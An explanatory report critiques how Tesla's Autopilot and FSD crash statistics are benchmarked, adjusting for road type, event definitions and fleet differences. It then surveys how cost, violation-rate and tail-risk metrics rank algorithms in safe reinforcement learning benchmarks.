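Autopilot's advantage seems to have grown nearly fivefold between 2018 and early 2024. About half of that growth, in proportional terms, occurred because the comparison group's distance between crashes halved. Tesla changed that group during this period. Until early 2021, it reported separately on cars driven without Autopilot but with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, and on cars with neither. It then merged or redefined these categories, but Goodall found the wording too unclear to connect the new figures with the older series.

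The comparison group's figure also rose 58% in the year to early 2025, then lost most of that gain by the autumn. Tesla gave no crash counts or mileages in these reports, so readers could not tell whether chance, road mix or something else caused these swings.

Tesla also published a US average, which rose from 481,000 miles per crash in the first report to 670,000 by the third quarter of 2024, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Just Released Autopilot Crash Data. We Have Doubts* (2024). Autopilot's figure for that quarter was 7.08 million miles, more than ten times the average. In July 2025 Tesla's chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that "a car on FSD being 10x safer" would drive sales, according to a Reuters investigation of the company's statistics (2026). The data behind the claim combined FSD with Autopilot, a different product that contributed many easy highway miles.

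### Goodall's correction for road type and age

Goodall examined eleven quarters of Tesla's reports, from mid-2018 to early 2021, to find out how much of Autopilot's advantage came from where people used it. Tesla did not publish the mix of roads people drove on or the crash risk on each type, so he took both from other studies. The road mix came from an unpublished study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas, much of it carried out around Boston. Drivers in that study did 93% of their Autopilot miles and 30% of their manual miles on roads with limits of at least 55 miles an hour, which he treated as freeways. The crash risk came from SHRP 2, a federal study that recorded 3,500 drivers in their own cars between 2012 and 2014. Those drivers had 2.01 times as many police-reportable or worse crashes per mile off freeways as on them.

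In the first quarter of 2021, Tesla's figures amount to 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot and 48.8 without it, a 51% lower rate with Autopilot. If non-freeway roads are 2.01 times as risky as freeways, Autopilot's overall rate implies about 22.3 crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 44.9 elsewhere. Weighting those two rates by the road mix of the SHRP 2 drivers, who did 28% of their miles on freeways, gives 38.6. The same adjustment raises the manual rate only to 49.5, because manual driving already had a road mix close to that of SHRP 2. After adjustment, the Autopilot rate is 22% lower than the manual rate.

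| Average over eleven quarters | Autopilot, crashes per 100 million miles | Manual with active safety | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Tesla reported | 27.6 | 48.7 | 43% fewer |
| Adjusted for road type | 44.6 | 49.4 | 10% fewer |

In two of the quarters, both in 2019, Autopilot had the higher crash rate after the adjustment. Goodall then corrected for age. Nearly half of Tesla owners in a 2018 survey were between 55 and 74, and fewer than 1% were under 25, the group that crashes most. The correction raised Tesla's estimated crash rates by about 10%. This changes comparisons with the national crash rate, but the gap between Autopilot and manual driving stays at about 10% because he applied the same age distribution to both.

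The result depends heavily on the figure of 2.01. SHRP 2 recorded slightly fewer airbag crashes per mile off freeways than on them, but only about nine such crashes in all. Tesla later published data on more than 12,000 airbag crashes in manually driven cars, with about 3.5 times as many per mile off freeways as on them. Goodall's formula gives Autopilot 47% fewer crashes than manual driving with the SHRP 2 airbag ratio, and about a third more with Tesla's. Tesla's road classes don't match Goodall's exactly, so neither number is a good estimate of Autopilot's safety, but the range shows that the headline figures were of little use for judging it without mileage by road type.

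The event definition matters even more when Autopilot is compared with the country as a whole. Per 100 million miles, SHRP 2 drivers had 27 airbag crashes, 257 crashes classed as severe, and 668 that were either severe or police-reportable. Autopilot's road-adjusted rate of 38.6 is 43% above the lowest of these rates and 94% below the highest. Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or other active restraint deployed, and Goodall concluded that no direct comparison was possible without more information about Tesla's threshold.

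### The method of November 2025

In November 2025 Tesla published a report that covered only FSD and gave both crash counts and mileages. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) lists 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion North American miles, or one per 5,109,476 miles. Tesla compared this with a US average of one per 698,781 miles, a ratio of 7.3, and advertised seven times fewer major collisions.

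A major collision is one in which an airbag or another non-reversible restraint, such as an explosive seat-belt tensioner, deploys. A minor collision changes the car's speed by at least 8 kilometres an hour within 150 milliseconds without deploying a restraint. Both definitions come from a federal rule on crash recorders and rely on the car's sensors, so nobody has to decide who was to blame. They suit collisions with other vehicles better than collisions with people. A two-tonne car that hits an 80-kilogram pedestrian at 50 kilometres an hour loses only about 2 kilometres an hour, so a fatal collision could count as neither major nor minor unless a restraint deployed.

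Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact. This includes many crashes in which the driver takes over too late or the system disengages just before impact, but excludes a crash in which the driver takes over six seconds before impact and can't recover from a situation the software created. Federal crash reporting uses a 30-second window.

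The US average uses a different event definition. Tesla says it divided the miles driven by all vehicles in the country by the estimated number of vehicles in police-reported crashes from which at least one passenger vehicle was towed. Many cars are towed for damage such as a bent wheel without any airbag deploying. The count also seems to include every vehicle in such a crash, so a car with a scratched bumper counts if the other car was towed, whereas a Tesla counts only if its own restraints deploy.

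Marco Benedetti, a former federal statistician now at the University of Michigan, redid the older ten-times comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes for both sides, and the ratio fell to about three. The same correction would reduce the November figure from 7.3 to a little over two. By these rough numbers, the average American vehicle goes about as far between airbag crashes as a manually driven Tesla with active safety features, although the Tesla is usually much newer.

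Two mismatches in the method work against Tesla by making the American average look safer than it is. Tesla's cars report collisions automatically, while the national estimate misses crashes that nobody reported to the police. Tesla cites a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage go unreported. The national mileage also includes lorries and motorcycles, but the crash survey covers only crashes in which a passenger vehicle was towed. Both mismatches are probably smaller than the one between counting airbag deployments and counting towed vehicles, since a crash that disables a car is more likely than most to reach the police.

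Federal sources do not divide tow-away crashes by road type as Tesla does, and they have no count that matches its minor collisions. Tesla estimated both using data from its own manually driven cars. For minor collisions, it divided the national figure of 698,781 miles per major collision by 3.05, the approximate ratio of minor to major collisions in that fleet. Tesla presents the result, about 229,000 miles, as the distance between minor collisions for the average American driver. Fortune (2026) later used that figure as a benchmark for Tesla's robotaxis, although nobody had measured it.

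The claim of seven times fewer minor collisions therefore adds almost nothing to the claim about major ones. Cars using FSD also have about three minor collisions for every major one, so the calculation gives nearly the same ratio for minor collisions as for major ones, whatever the true American rate of minor collisions. Any error from comparing airbag deployments with tow-aways carries over in full to the minor-collision ratio.

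The highway benchmarks have a similar weakness, since they rest on the assumption that other Americans' crashes divide between road types as Tesla owners' do. Road mix also affects the overall comparison. Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, quotes Tesla's highway figures in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025) as 8.9 million miles per major collision with FSD and 1.5 million for the US average, a ratio of 5.9. Tesla claims a ratio of five off highways. It had these separate figures but led with the overall ratio of 7.3, which is higher than either. That can happen only because FSD does a larger share of its driving on highways than the average US driver does.

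### Tesla's defence and Koopman's objections

Tesla's best argument is for comparing FSD with manual driving in its own fleet instead of with the US average. It calls this "the most direct and statistically valid comparison", because both groups use the same sensors, thresholds and reporting system. The argument is sound within limits. The comparison removes the mismatch between counting crashes by airbag deployment and counting them by towing, as well as most of the difference in vehicle age. Reuters puts the average Tesla at 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle at 12.8.

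The same argument undermines Tesla's advertised figure of seven times fewer collisions. On Koopman's highway figures, a manually driven Tesla with active safety features travels 5 million miles between major collisions, so FSD's advantage is 1.8 times rather than 5.9. A buyer could easily miss this difference in baseline. On its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page, Tesla says that cars with FSD engaged have fewer collisions than "those driven without", then gives the figure of seven in the next sentence. Tesla North reported the sevenfold reduction as a comparison with manually driven vehicles.

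Koopman accepts that a comparison within Tesla's fleet is the right way to judge whether FSD helps, but he doubts that Tesla's data can support it. The last column below indicates which of his main objections still apply to such a comparison.

| Objection | Direction of bias, according to Koopman | Still applies within Tesla's fleet? |
|---|---|---|
| The average US car is over 12 years old and lacks newer safety features | Favours FSD | Partly, if cars using FSD are newer than other Teslas |
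| The US average includes tow-aways without an airbag deployment | Favours FSD | No |
| Drivers use FSD on easier miles | Favours FSD | Yes |
| Tesla looks back only five seconds | Favours FSD | Yes |
| The worst crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them | Favours FSD | Partly, since both groups lose crashes |
| Tesla may have failed to count some severe crashes | Potentially favours FSD | Unknown |
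| FSD owners may be more mature drivers in areas with better roads | Not stated, though his examples favour FSD | Yes |
| Tesla does not publish deaths | Hard to say | Yes |

The objection about easier miles is the most serious, because more data of the same kind would not remove it. Koopman cites reports that FSD switches off in sun glare, when people also drive badly. The human then drives the dangerous stretch, and any crash more than five seconds later is counted as a manual-driving crash. He also divides 6.4 billion FSD miles by about 2.9 million equipped cars and gets roughly 2,200 miles per car, which suggests that many owners rarely or never use the system. Those who do use it may differ from the rest.

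His argument about highways is less convincing. He compares Tesla's ratio of off-highway to highway crashes with federal figures in which rural roads are deadlier than urban ones, and finds that they differ by a factor of 5.7. But many rural roads are not highways in Tesla's sense, and speed affects deaths much more than it affects airbag deployments. He is right that Tesla's definition of a highway was vague, but the factor of 5.7 does not measure the error.

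Koopman judged that "we can conclude nothing useful" about FSD's practical safety from the report, and that a fair comparison might or might not show it to be more dangerous. In June 2026 two US senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, raised four of the criticisms in a letter to the federal road-safety regulator (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They objected to the mismatched crash definitions, the age of the benchmark cars, the five-second window and the loss of data in severe crashes. The first two don't greatly affect comparisons between Teslas. The senators did not mention drivers' choice of easier miles.

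The exaggeration could affect how people drive. Reuters reports that in November 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, showed shareholders a chart with the words "85% less crashes". He told them Tesla would look closely at the statistics and then, within a month or two, let drivers text while using FSD. Six months later, Tesla still did not allow this.

### The European filing

Tesla made a more careful case to European regulators when it sought an exemption for new technology. Its *Article 39* filing compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, on four classes of road. The collision data cover North America from January to October 2025, and Tesla says the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, helped check them. The rates below are major collisions per million miles.

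| Road class | FSD collisions | FSD rate | Manual rate | Rate ratio (95% interval) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.55 (0.46 to 0.66) | 45% fewer |
| Arterial | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.31 (0.22 to 0.45) | 69% fewer |
| Urban collector | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.50 (0.43 to 0.59) | 50% fewer |
| Local access | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.60 (0.45 to 0.79) | 40% fewer |

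The reductions of 40% to 69% mean that the benchmark rate of major collisions per mile was 1.7 to 3.2 times FSD's, while Tesla was advertising a factor of seven in the United States. FSD's record is nearly identical in the two documents, at about 5.0 million miles per major collision in the filing and 5.1 million in the American report, so almost all of the difference comes from the benchmark.

Combining the four classes overstates FSD's advantage. Across all roads, FSD had 61% fewer major collisions per mile than manual drivers (a factor of 2.5), but 63% of its miles were on highways, compared with 46% of theirs. Applying FSD's four rates to the manual drivers' mix of roads reduces the difference to 48% (a factor of 1.9). This is probably the fairest single number the published data allow.

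Other differences remain within each road class. Tesla lists four kinds of exposure that it cannot control for across its fleet:

- traffic density and congestion
- weather and road surface
- time of day and lighting
- the complexity of the situation, such as unprotected turns, merges in heavy traffic and construction zones

Tesla says these factors could influence where and when drivers choose FSD, and asks readers to treat the results as associations, "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment". Its product page gives the factor of seven without that warning.

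A hypothetical example shows how much such choices could explain. Suppose a difficult mile on a local street carries five times the risk of an easy one, and FSD doesn't change the risk of either. If an easy mile has a risk of 1, and 80% of FSD miles are easy but only 50% of manual miles are, the average risk is 1.8 for FSD and 3.0 for manual driving. FSD then appears to have 40% fewer collisions per mile, the same as the filing's result for local streets. Nobody knows whether drivers choose their miles that selectively, and explaining the 69% reduction on arterial roads would require a stronger selection effect.

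The two groups of cars also differ. Tesla restricted the FSD group to cars with Hardware 4, a computer it began installing in 2023. The manual group covers 25 billion miles in ten months, which is most of what Tesla's whole American fleet drives by hand in that time, so it must include many older cars. The five-second window also affects FSD's rate more than the manual rate, because FSD had only 382 major collisions, compared with 12,668 for manual driving. If a longer window moved 100 collisions from manual driving to FSD, FSD's rate would rise by 26% and the manual rate would fall by less than 1%.

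The European figures show how large such background differences can be. Teslas driven manually with active safety features had 0.117 major collisions per million miles on European highways, 45% fewer than the same kind of car on North American highways. FSD in North America had 0.118. Driving manually in Europe instead of North America was thus associated with nearly the same reduction as using FSD. Different roads, drivers and traffic can evidently nearly halve the rate of major collisions with no change in automation. This doesn't prove that they explain FSD's lower rate, but a twofold difference within one manufacturer's fleet is too small to credit to the software without controlling for them.

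One table in the filing lists zero minor collisions over 160 million North American miles for older Teslas without active safety features, and gives a confidence interval for that zero. Tesla notes elsewhere in the filing that these cars do not record minor collisions. A reader who saw only the table would conclude that the oldest Teslas were the safest.

### Tests and customer driving in Europe

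Tesla also reported more than 793,000 miles of FSD testing by its own drivers in eight European countries, with no major or minor collision attributed to the system's performance. By the rule of three, these data are consistent with a rate as high as one such collision per 264,000 miles. Elsewhere the filing gives the distance as 993,940 miles, which would lower that limit to one per 331,000 miles.

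European customers driving Teslas manually with active safety features had a major or minor collision about once every 853,000 miles. At that rate, a fleet would have a 39% chance of covering 793,000 miles without one. Tesla's trained staff also drove nearly 2 million miles manually in Europe to collect data for the software, and the filing lists no collisions for those miles either. The lack of collisions with FSD may therefore be due more to the drivers than to the software.

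Counting only collisions attributed to the system makes it easier to report zero, although the filing's table lists no collisions of any kind in these tests. General Motors has used a similar definition over far more miles. Koopman cites its claim of no at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles with Super Cruise, its driver-assistance system. Over the same distance on highways, manually driven Teslas with active safety features would have about 150 airbag crashes, regardless of fault. Super Cruise users have presumably been in crashes too, but the claim doesn't include the number.

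Customers in five European countries began using Tesla's FSD between April and June 2026. By late July, Tesla was claiming 5.2 times fewer collisions than with manual driving over 65 million kilometres (Alvarez, 2026, *Europe*). A month later the factor was 4.1. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the counts behind the later figure.

| To 24 August 2026 | FSD collisions | FSD distance | Manual collisions | Manual distance |
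|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 3 | 65.5 million km | 137 | 578.1 million km |
| Other roads | 9 | 36.6 million km | 490 | 717.6 million km |
| Total | 12 | 102.1 million km | 627 | 1,295.7 million km |

The 95% interval for the factor of 4.1 is wide, from about 2.4 to 8, because there were only 12 collisions. Road mix inflates the estimate again, since 64% of FSD's distance was on highways, compared with 45% for manual drivers. Applying the manual mix to FSD's rates lowers the estimate to about 3.1. The comparison still favours FSD, and its baseline is far better than the American average, but it is still affected by every uncontrolled factor on Tesla's list.

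Small counts also led to a plain error. In the July data, FSD had no highway collisions in 41.9 million kilometres, while manual drivers had 88 in 429.3 million. EVANNEX (2026), a seller of Tesla accessories, described this as 8.5 times safer, but a ratio with zero collisions on one side has no finite value. Manual drivers would have had about 8.6 collisions over FSD's distance, which appears to be the source of the 8.5. At 95% confidence, the data supported a collision rate for FSD at least 2.9 times lower than for manual drivers. FSD had its first three highway collisions within the next month.

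### Tesla's figures in 2026

Tesla updates its American report every quarter. According to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*, each update covers a rolling twelve months, so consecutive updates share nine months of driving. A bad quarter is therefore averaged with three others, and subtracting one total from the next does not give the latest quarter's collisions.

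The February 2026 update, as Drive Tesla Canada reported it, has the following figures.

| Group | Major collisions | Miles | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSD | 830 | 4.4 billion | 5.3 million |
| Manual, with active safety | over 16,000 | 35 billion | 2.2 million |
| Manual, without active safety | 250 | 214 million | 855,000 |
| US average | nearly 5 million | 3.3 trillion | 660,000 |

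FSD's distance between collisions rose from 7.3 times the US average in November to 8.0 times. Most of that rise came from a drop of about 6% in the US average, as FSD's own distance grew by only about 4%. FSD's distance was 2.4 times that of manually driven Teslas with active safety features.

By November 2026 Tesla was advertising nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. According to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post highly critical of the company, the share of FSD miles off highways had risen from 36% in the November 2025 report to 42% in October 2026. At the collision rates in the European filing, that shift would cut FSD's overall distance between major collisions by about 6%, even if the system was as safe as before on every type of road.

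Motorhead also contends that miles per collision have declined in Tesla's own reports. If so, the headline ratio could have risen to nine only if the American benchmark fell faster or Tesla changed its method. A decline in overall miles per collision would show that FSD had become more dangerous only if it was larger than the move to city streets can explain.

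## Cost and violation scores in safe reinforcement learning, 2019 to 2026

The ranking of systems trained in simulation often depends on how researchers turn unsafe events into a score, even when every system has the same tasks, number of steps and definition of an unsafe event. Researchers can control these conditions in simulation, but Tesla cannot control where its customers drive, so the mix of roads distorts its crash rates.

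In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward after each action. Over many attempts, it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, for steps on which the program does something unsafe.

### The constrained Markov decision process

Researchers usually write the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit, d, on the total. One run of the task is an episode. If an episode lasts T steps, with reward r_t and cost c_t at step t, then

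return R = r_0 + r_1 + … + r_(T−1)

episodic cost C = c_0 + c_1 + … + c_(T−1)

The aim is to find the policy that maximizes E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d, where E is the average over the episodes the policy would produce. A single episode can exceed the limit d by any amount if enough others fall below it.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the simulated robot tasks that most later studies use. In the navigation tasks, a robot drives to a series of goals and incurs cost when it enters a hazard or hits an obstacle. In the velocity tasks, it runs forward and incurs cost when it exceeds a speed limit. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and researchers usually set the cost limit at 25. In tasks where each unsafe step adds one point of cost, this limit allows the robot to be unsafe for 2.5% of a 1,000-step episode.

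Many algorithms enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which weights cost against reward. They maximize E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), and raise λ while the average cost is above the limit. Because λ is adjusted using past costs, it lags behind changes in the policy, and the cost tends to swing above and below the limit during training. The names of these algorithms often end in "-Lag". PPO-Lag, for example, adds a multiplier to PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost.

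Formal definitions often discount later costs, multiplying the cost at step t by γ^t, with γ typically 0.99, while benchmarks report the plain sum. A policy that incurs 0.025 points per step has a plain cost of 25 over 1,000 steps but a discounted cost of 2.5, so readers need to know which one a limit applies to.

### Safety Gym and the cost rate

OpenAI released Safety Gym, the first standard set of tasks for the field, in 2019. It had three main measures, which Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, describe as the average return, the average episodic cost and the cost rate. The first two describe how a policy performs, while the third covers the whole of training:

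cost rate = total cost during training ÷ total steps taken during training

The cost rate is the closest equivalent to crashes per mile, with steps instead of miles as the measure of exposure. It includes the mistakes a program makes while learning, which a test of the finished policy leaves out. Those mistakes can cause damage if the program learns on a physical robot.

Researchers can lower the cost rate by training for longer. Suppose a program incurs 100,000 points of cost in its first million steps and none afterwards. Its cost rate is 0.1 if training stops there and 0.01 if it continues to ten million steps, although the total cost is the same. Two cost rates are comparable only if training lasted equally long, and anyone concerned about damage to a robot also needs the total cost.

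### How the limit decides the winner

Safety-Gymnasium normalizes both scores. It divides a policy's reward by the reward that PPO earned on the same task, and its cost by the limit:

normalized cost = average episodic cost ÷ d

A normalized cost of 1 or less counts as safe, and the best algorithm on a task is the safe one with the highest reward. Ji and colleagues trained every algorithm with a cost limit of 25. The table below gives their results for four algorithms on PointGoal1, a navigation task, with the normalized cost recalculated for two other limits. CUP, TRPO-Lag and CPO are all designed to keep the cost within the limit.

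| Algorithm | Reward | Cost | Cost ÷ 20 | Cost ÷ 25 | Cost ÷ 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 11.99 | 18.15 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| TRPO-Lag | 18.99 | 22.87 | 1.14 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| CPO | 20.52 | 27.44 | 1.37 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| PPO | 26.32 | 48.20 | 2.41 | 1.93 | 1.61 |

The best safe algorithm is CUP at a cost limit of 20, TRPO-Lag at 25 and CPO at 30. At 50, it would be PPO, which is not designed to limit cost. Small differences in cost can also change the ranking. PCPO earned a reward of 18.79 at a cost of 20.48. At a limit of 20, it would rank below CUP, which earned a third less reward, because its cost is 0.48 over the limit.

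These recalculations are a little unfair, since the algorithms would have learned different policies for a different limit. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) retrained PPO-Lag for limits of 15, 25 and 35. The policies adapted to each limit, but lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the reward much more than raising it to 35 increased the reward. A comparison at one limit therefore gives little idea of how much reward an algorithm would lose at a stricter one.

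Random variation can also push an algorithm's measured cost over the limit. On the CarGoal task, *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) reports a return of 27.70 for PPO-Lag at a cost of 26.8, with a margin of error of 2.0, and a return of 27.11 for its own algorithm, CSPO, at a cost of 24.0. CSPO won because PPO-Lag was over the limit of 25, but PPO-Lag's true average cost could have been just under it.

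Normalizing the reward by dividing it by PPO's reward causes a separate problem, because PPO sometimes fails at the task. On PointPush1, where a robot has to push a box to a goal, PPO earned 0.82 and an algorithm called RCPO earned 4.35, which gave RCPO a normalized reward of 5.30. That score is high mostly because PPO earned so little.

Averages across tasks can also hide violations. Ji and colleagues write that all the safe algorithms kept their average costs within the limit on the velocity tasks. But TRPO-Lag had a normalized cost of 2.38 with the humanoid robot, well over the limit. Its average over the six velocity tasks was 0.98 only because its costs with some of the other robots were far below the limit.

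### Two policies with the same average cost

Suppose a researcher tests two policies, each for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps. Policy A incurs a cost of 25 in every episode. Policy B incurs no cost in 95 episodes and a cost of 500 in each of the other 5.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per episode | 25 | 25 |
| Average cost per step | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Median cost per episode | 25 | 0 |
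| Episodes over a limit of 25 | 0% | 5% |
| Episodes with any cost | 100% | 5% |
| Average of the worst 10% of episodes | 25 | 250 |
| Average of the worst 5% of episodes | 25 | 500 |

Both policies have a total cost of 2,500 and meet a limit of 25 on average. A looks safer by the number of episodes over the limit or by its worst episodes, while B looks safer by median cost or by the number of episodes with any cost. Lowering the limit to 24 would reverse the ranking by share of episodes over the limit, because A would exceed it in every episode and B still in only 5%.

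The violation rate also depends on whether it is counted by episode or by batch. Training logs often give the average cost of a batch of episodes instead of each episode's cost. If a batch contains 20 episodes, B's average exceeds 25 whenever at least two are bad, which happens in about 26% of batches. B's violation rate is then 5% by episode and about 26% by batch, while A's is zero for both.

If cost is never negative and averages m, Markov's inequality implies that the fraction of episodes with cost at least a is at most m/a. With an average of 25, at most 25/500, or 5%, of episodes can reach a cost of 500, and B is at that maximum. A limit on average cost therefore restricts very costly episodes, but only loosely.

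A short test could easily miss policy B's bad episodes. Ten episodes would have a 60% chance of including none of them, and B would then appear to have zero cost. Eckel and colleagues tested their final Safety-Gymnasium policies for 10 episodes in each of three training runs. If all three runs had produced policy B, those 30 episodes would still have had a 21% chance of showing zero cost.

### The worst tenth of episodes

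In October 2026, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how common such policies are. Their measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which comes from finance and is the average of the worst share of outcomes. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes, sorted the costs from lowest to highest, C_(1) to C_(100), and averaged the last ten:

CVaR_0.1 = (C_(91) + C_(92) + … + C_(100)) ÷ 10

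One study classified a policy as tail-safe if the cost of its worst tenth of episodes was at most 25, the same limit the algorithms had for their average cost. It tested five algorithms on three navigation tasks, in nine combinations, and none was tail-safe. Costs in the worst tenth of episodes were between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit.

Eight of the nine combinations failed the ordinary test too, with average costs between 47 and 87, although the title suggests that these policies had passed as safe on ordinary scores. The exception was CPO on PointGoal1, which had an average cost of 19 and a tail cost of 139. It had also nearly stopped doing the task, with a return of 2.9, while three other algorithms had returns above 25. The results are strong evidence that these algorithms perform badly on navigation tasks, and weaker evidence that average cost hides the problem.

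A better match for policy B appears later in the paper. Tetteh and Fleming's OQ-SAC algorithm penalizes actions by their predicted tail cost. On PointPush1, its cost averaged 20 over all episodes and 204 over the worst tenth. They give the ratio as 10.2, but the worst tenth can't average more than ten times the overall mean, so the excess must come from rounding. A ratio of ten means that almost all the cost came from the worst tenth of episodes. The overall average was within the limit, so anyone who checked only that would have passed the policy. However, its return was about −0.1, so it would not have been useful anyway.

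They also tried to control the tails on navigation tasks with many hazards, using four kinds of stricter constraint in 38 training runs. One of the four gave the program its remaining cost allowance as an input, and another adjusted the multiplier using the highest-cost recent episodes. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero, but the tail stayed above about 130.

The velocity tasks were much easier. OQ-SAC kept its tail cost within 25 in every training run for three of the four robots, and in four of five runs for the fourth. Two simplified versions also succeeded on the two robots they were tested on, so the result doesn't depend on one special technique. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a tail is controllable when a policy can often produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. A robot in a velocity task can do this by running at a moderate speed, but a robot in a crowded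 arena may have no safe route to its goals.

To test this, they varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the tail rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With sixteen, the return fell to 6.8 and the tail reached 397. This fits their explanation, but they trained only one policy per setting, the result for two hazards broke the pattern, and the tail exceeded the limit even with one hazard.

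### Consecutive unsafe steps

An episodic cost of 25 might come from 25 brief incursions into a hazard or from one that lasted 25 steps. A robot that clips the edge of a hazard and leaves may be learning where the boundary is, while one that stays inside may do more damage. Eckel and colleagues proposed the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) to distinguish the two cases.

For each episode in a batch, they find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode. They then take the highest value in the batch:

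MCC = the largest value in the batch of (longest unsafe run ÷ episode length)

EMCC is the average of MCC over many batches. The researchers calculated it separately for each third of training and averaged only the highest 10% of values, to focus on the most dangerous behaviour. They tested five algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks and on Circle2D, a simple task of their own in which an agent tries to get as close as possible to the centre of a circle without entering a forbidden zone.

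On the hardest level of Circle2D, CPO and another algorithm, WCSAC, had the same cost rate over training, 0.11. But CPO's EMCC was 0.31 in the middle third of training and 0.20 in the last third, while WCSAC's was 0.57 and 0.50. WCSAC's worst unsafe stretches therefore lasted about half an episode or more, which the cost rate did not show.

EMCC works badly on its own. On three of the four Circle2D levels, TRPO-Lag had the lowest EMCC late in training because it had learned to cross the forbidden zone by the shortest path, regardless of the limit. Eckel and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve. On the SafetyPointCircle task, SAC-Lag's EMCC in the last third of training was 0.21, compared with 0.58 for TRPO-Lag, but its cost rate was nearly twice as high and its final policy had an average cost of 182, more than seven times the limit.

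Batch size also biases the comparison. TRPO-Lag and CPO collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch, while SAC-Lag and WCSAC collected one. Since MCC is the highest value in a batch, larger batches produce higher scores from identical behaviour. Suppose an agent is continuously unsafe for 80% of the time in 1% of episodes, and never unsafe otherwise. Averaging the highest 10% of MCC values then gives an EMCC of about 0.76 with batches of ten and 0.08 with batches of one. CPO scored lower than WCSAC despite its larger batches, so its advantage is more convincing than it looks. SAC-Lag's advantage over TRPO-Lag could be partly due to batch size.

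### Violations during training and after it

A score for the finished policy is enough if the program learns in simulation and people use only the result, because simulated crashes hurt nobody. If the program learns on a real machine, or continues to learn after release, violations during training matter as well. The two scores often rank algorithms differently. On the second Circle2D level, only SAC-Lag's final policy was within the cost limit of 5, with an average of 3.3 compared with 7.0 for CPO's. During training, however, SAC-Lag had incurred more cost than CPO, at 0.20 points per step compared with 0.12.

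Tomilin and colleagues measured both learning speed and violations in CRAX, a benchmark that runs on graphics processors and can simulate far more steps than Safety-Gymnasium in the same time. They trained each algorithm for 500 million steps on eight tasks, with ten training runs per task. For learning speed, they took the area under the curve of reward against training steps, relative to the best final reward on the task. For violations, they took the average amount by which cost exceeded the limit, as a fraction of the limit:

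cumulative violation = (1 / (d · (T_1 − T_0))) · ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt

Here C(t) is the average episodic cost after t training steps, and the integral runs from the start of training, T_0, to the end, T_1. Low-cost periods can't offset high-cost ones. A program whose cost alternates evenly between 0 and 50 has an average cost of 25 but a cumulative violation of 0.5.

P3O, which applies a growing penalty when cost exceeds the limit, learned fastest. Its average efficiency was 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lag and 0.48 for PPOPID, a version of PPO-Lag with a multiplier designed to swing less. P3O also had the highest cumulative violation on five of the eight tasks, and on two others none of the four algorithms ever exceeded the limit. On the velocity task with a humanoid robot, P3O's average overshoot was larger than the limit itself. All four algorithms finished training on that task within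 the limit, so a table of final scores would have shown no difference in compliance between P3O and FOCOPS, which never exceeded it.

Whether P3O is a good choice therefore depends on where the training takes place. Across all three difficulty levels, its final policies had the highest safe reward in 8 of 24 cases, more than any other algorithm. That result would justify its early violations in simulation, but most engineers training a physical humanoid would probably prefer an algorithm that learns more slowly.

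The two tasks without violations are weak tests of safety. Even PPO, which ignores cost, finished within the limit on both, so the limit had no effect there. Including such tasks in a benchmark raises the percentage of tasks on which every algorithm counts as safe.

### Violation frequency and recovery time

Belouadah and colleagues looked instead at how often training exceeds the limit and how long it takes to return. They divided training into epochs of 20,000 steps, or about 20 full episodes, and counted an epoch as a violation if its average cost was above the limit. They defined three measures:

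- Violation frequency is the share of epochs with an average cost above the limit.
- Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the average cost is back within the limit.
- Reward preservation is the return after the recovery divided by the return before it.

The comparison covered CSPO and eleven other algorithms on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with 10 million training steps and five training runs for each. CSPO adds a correction to the usual multiplier when cost exceeds the limit. The correction is smaller where the cost is more sensitive to changes in the policy, which is meant to prevent overshooting. The results below give violations as a number of epochs.

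| Task | Algorithm | Epochs over the limit | Average time to safety (epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | CSPO | 66 | 3.1 |
| PointGoal | PPO-Lag | 112 | 7.1 |
| PointButton | CSPO | 104 | 3.7 |
| PointButton | PPO-Lag | 83 | 5.1 |
| Humanoid | CSPO | 101 | 4.9 |
| Humanoid | CUP | 36 | 6.3 |

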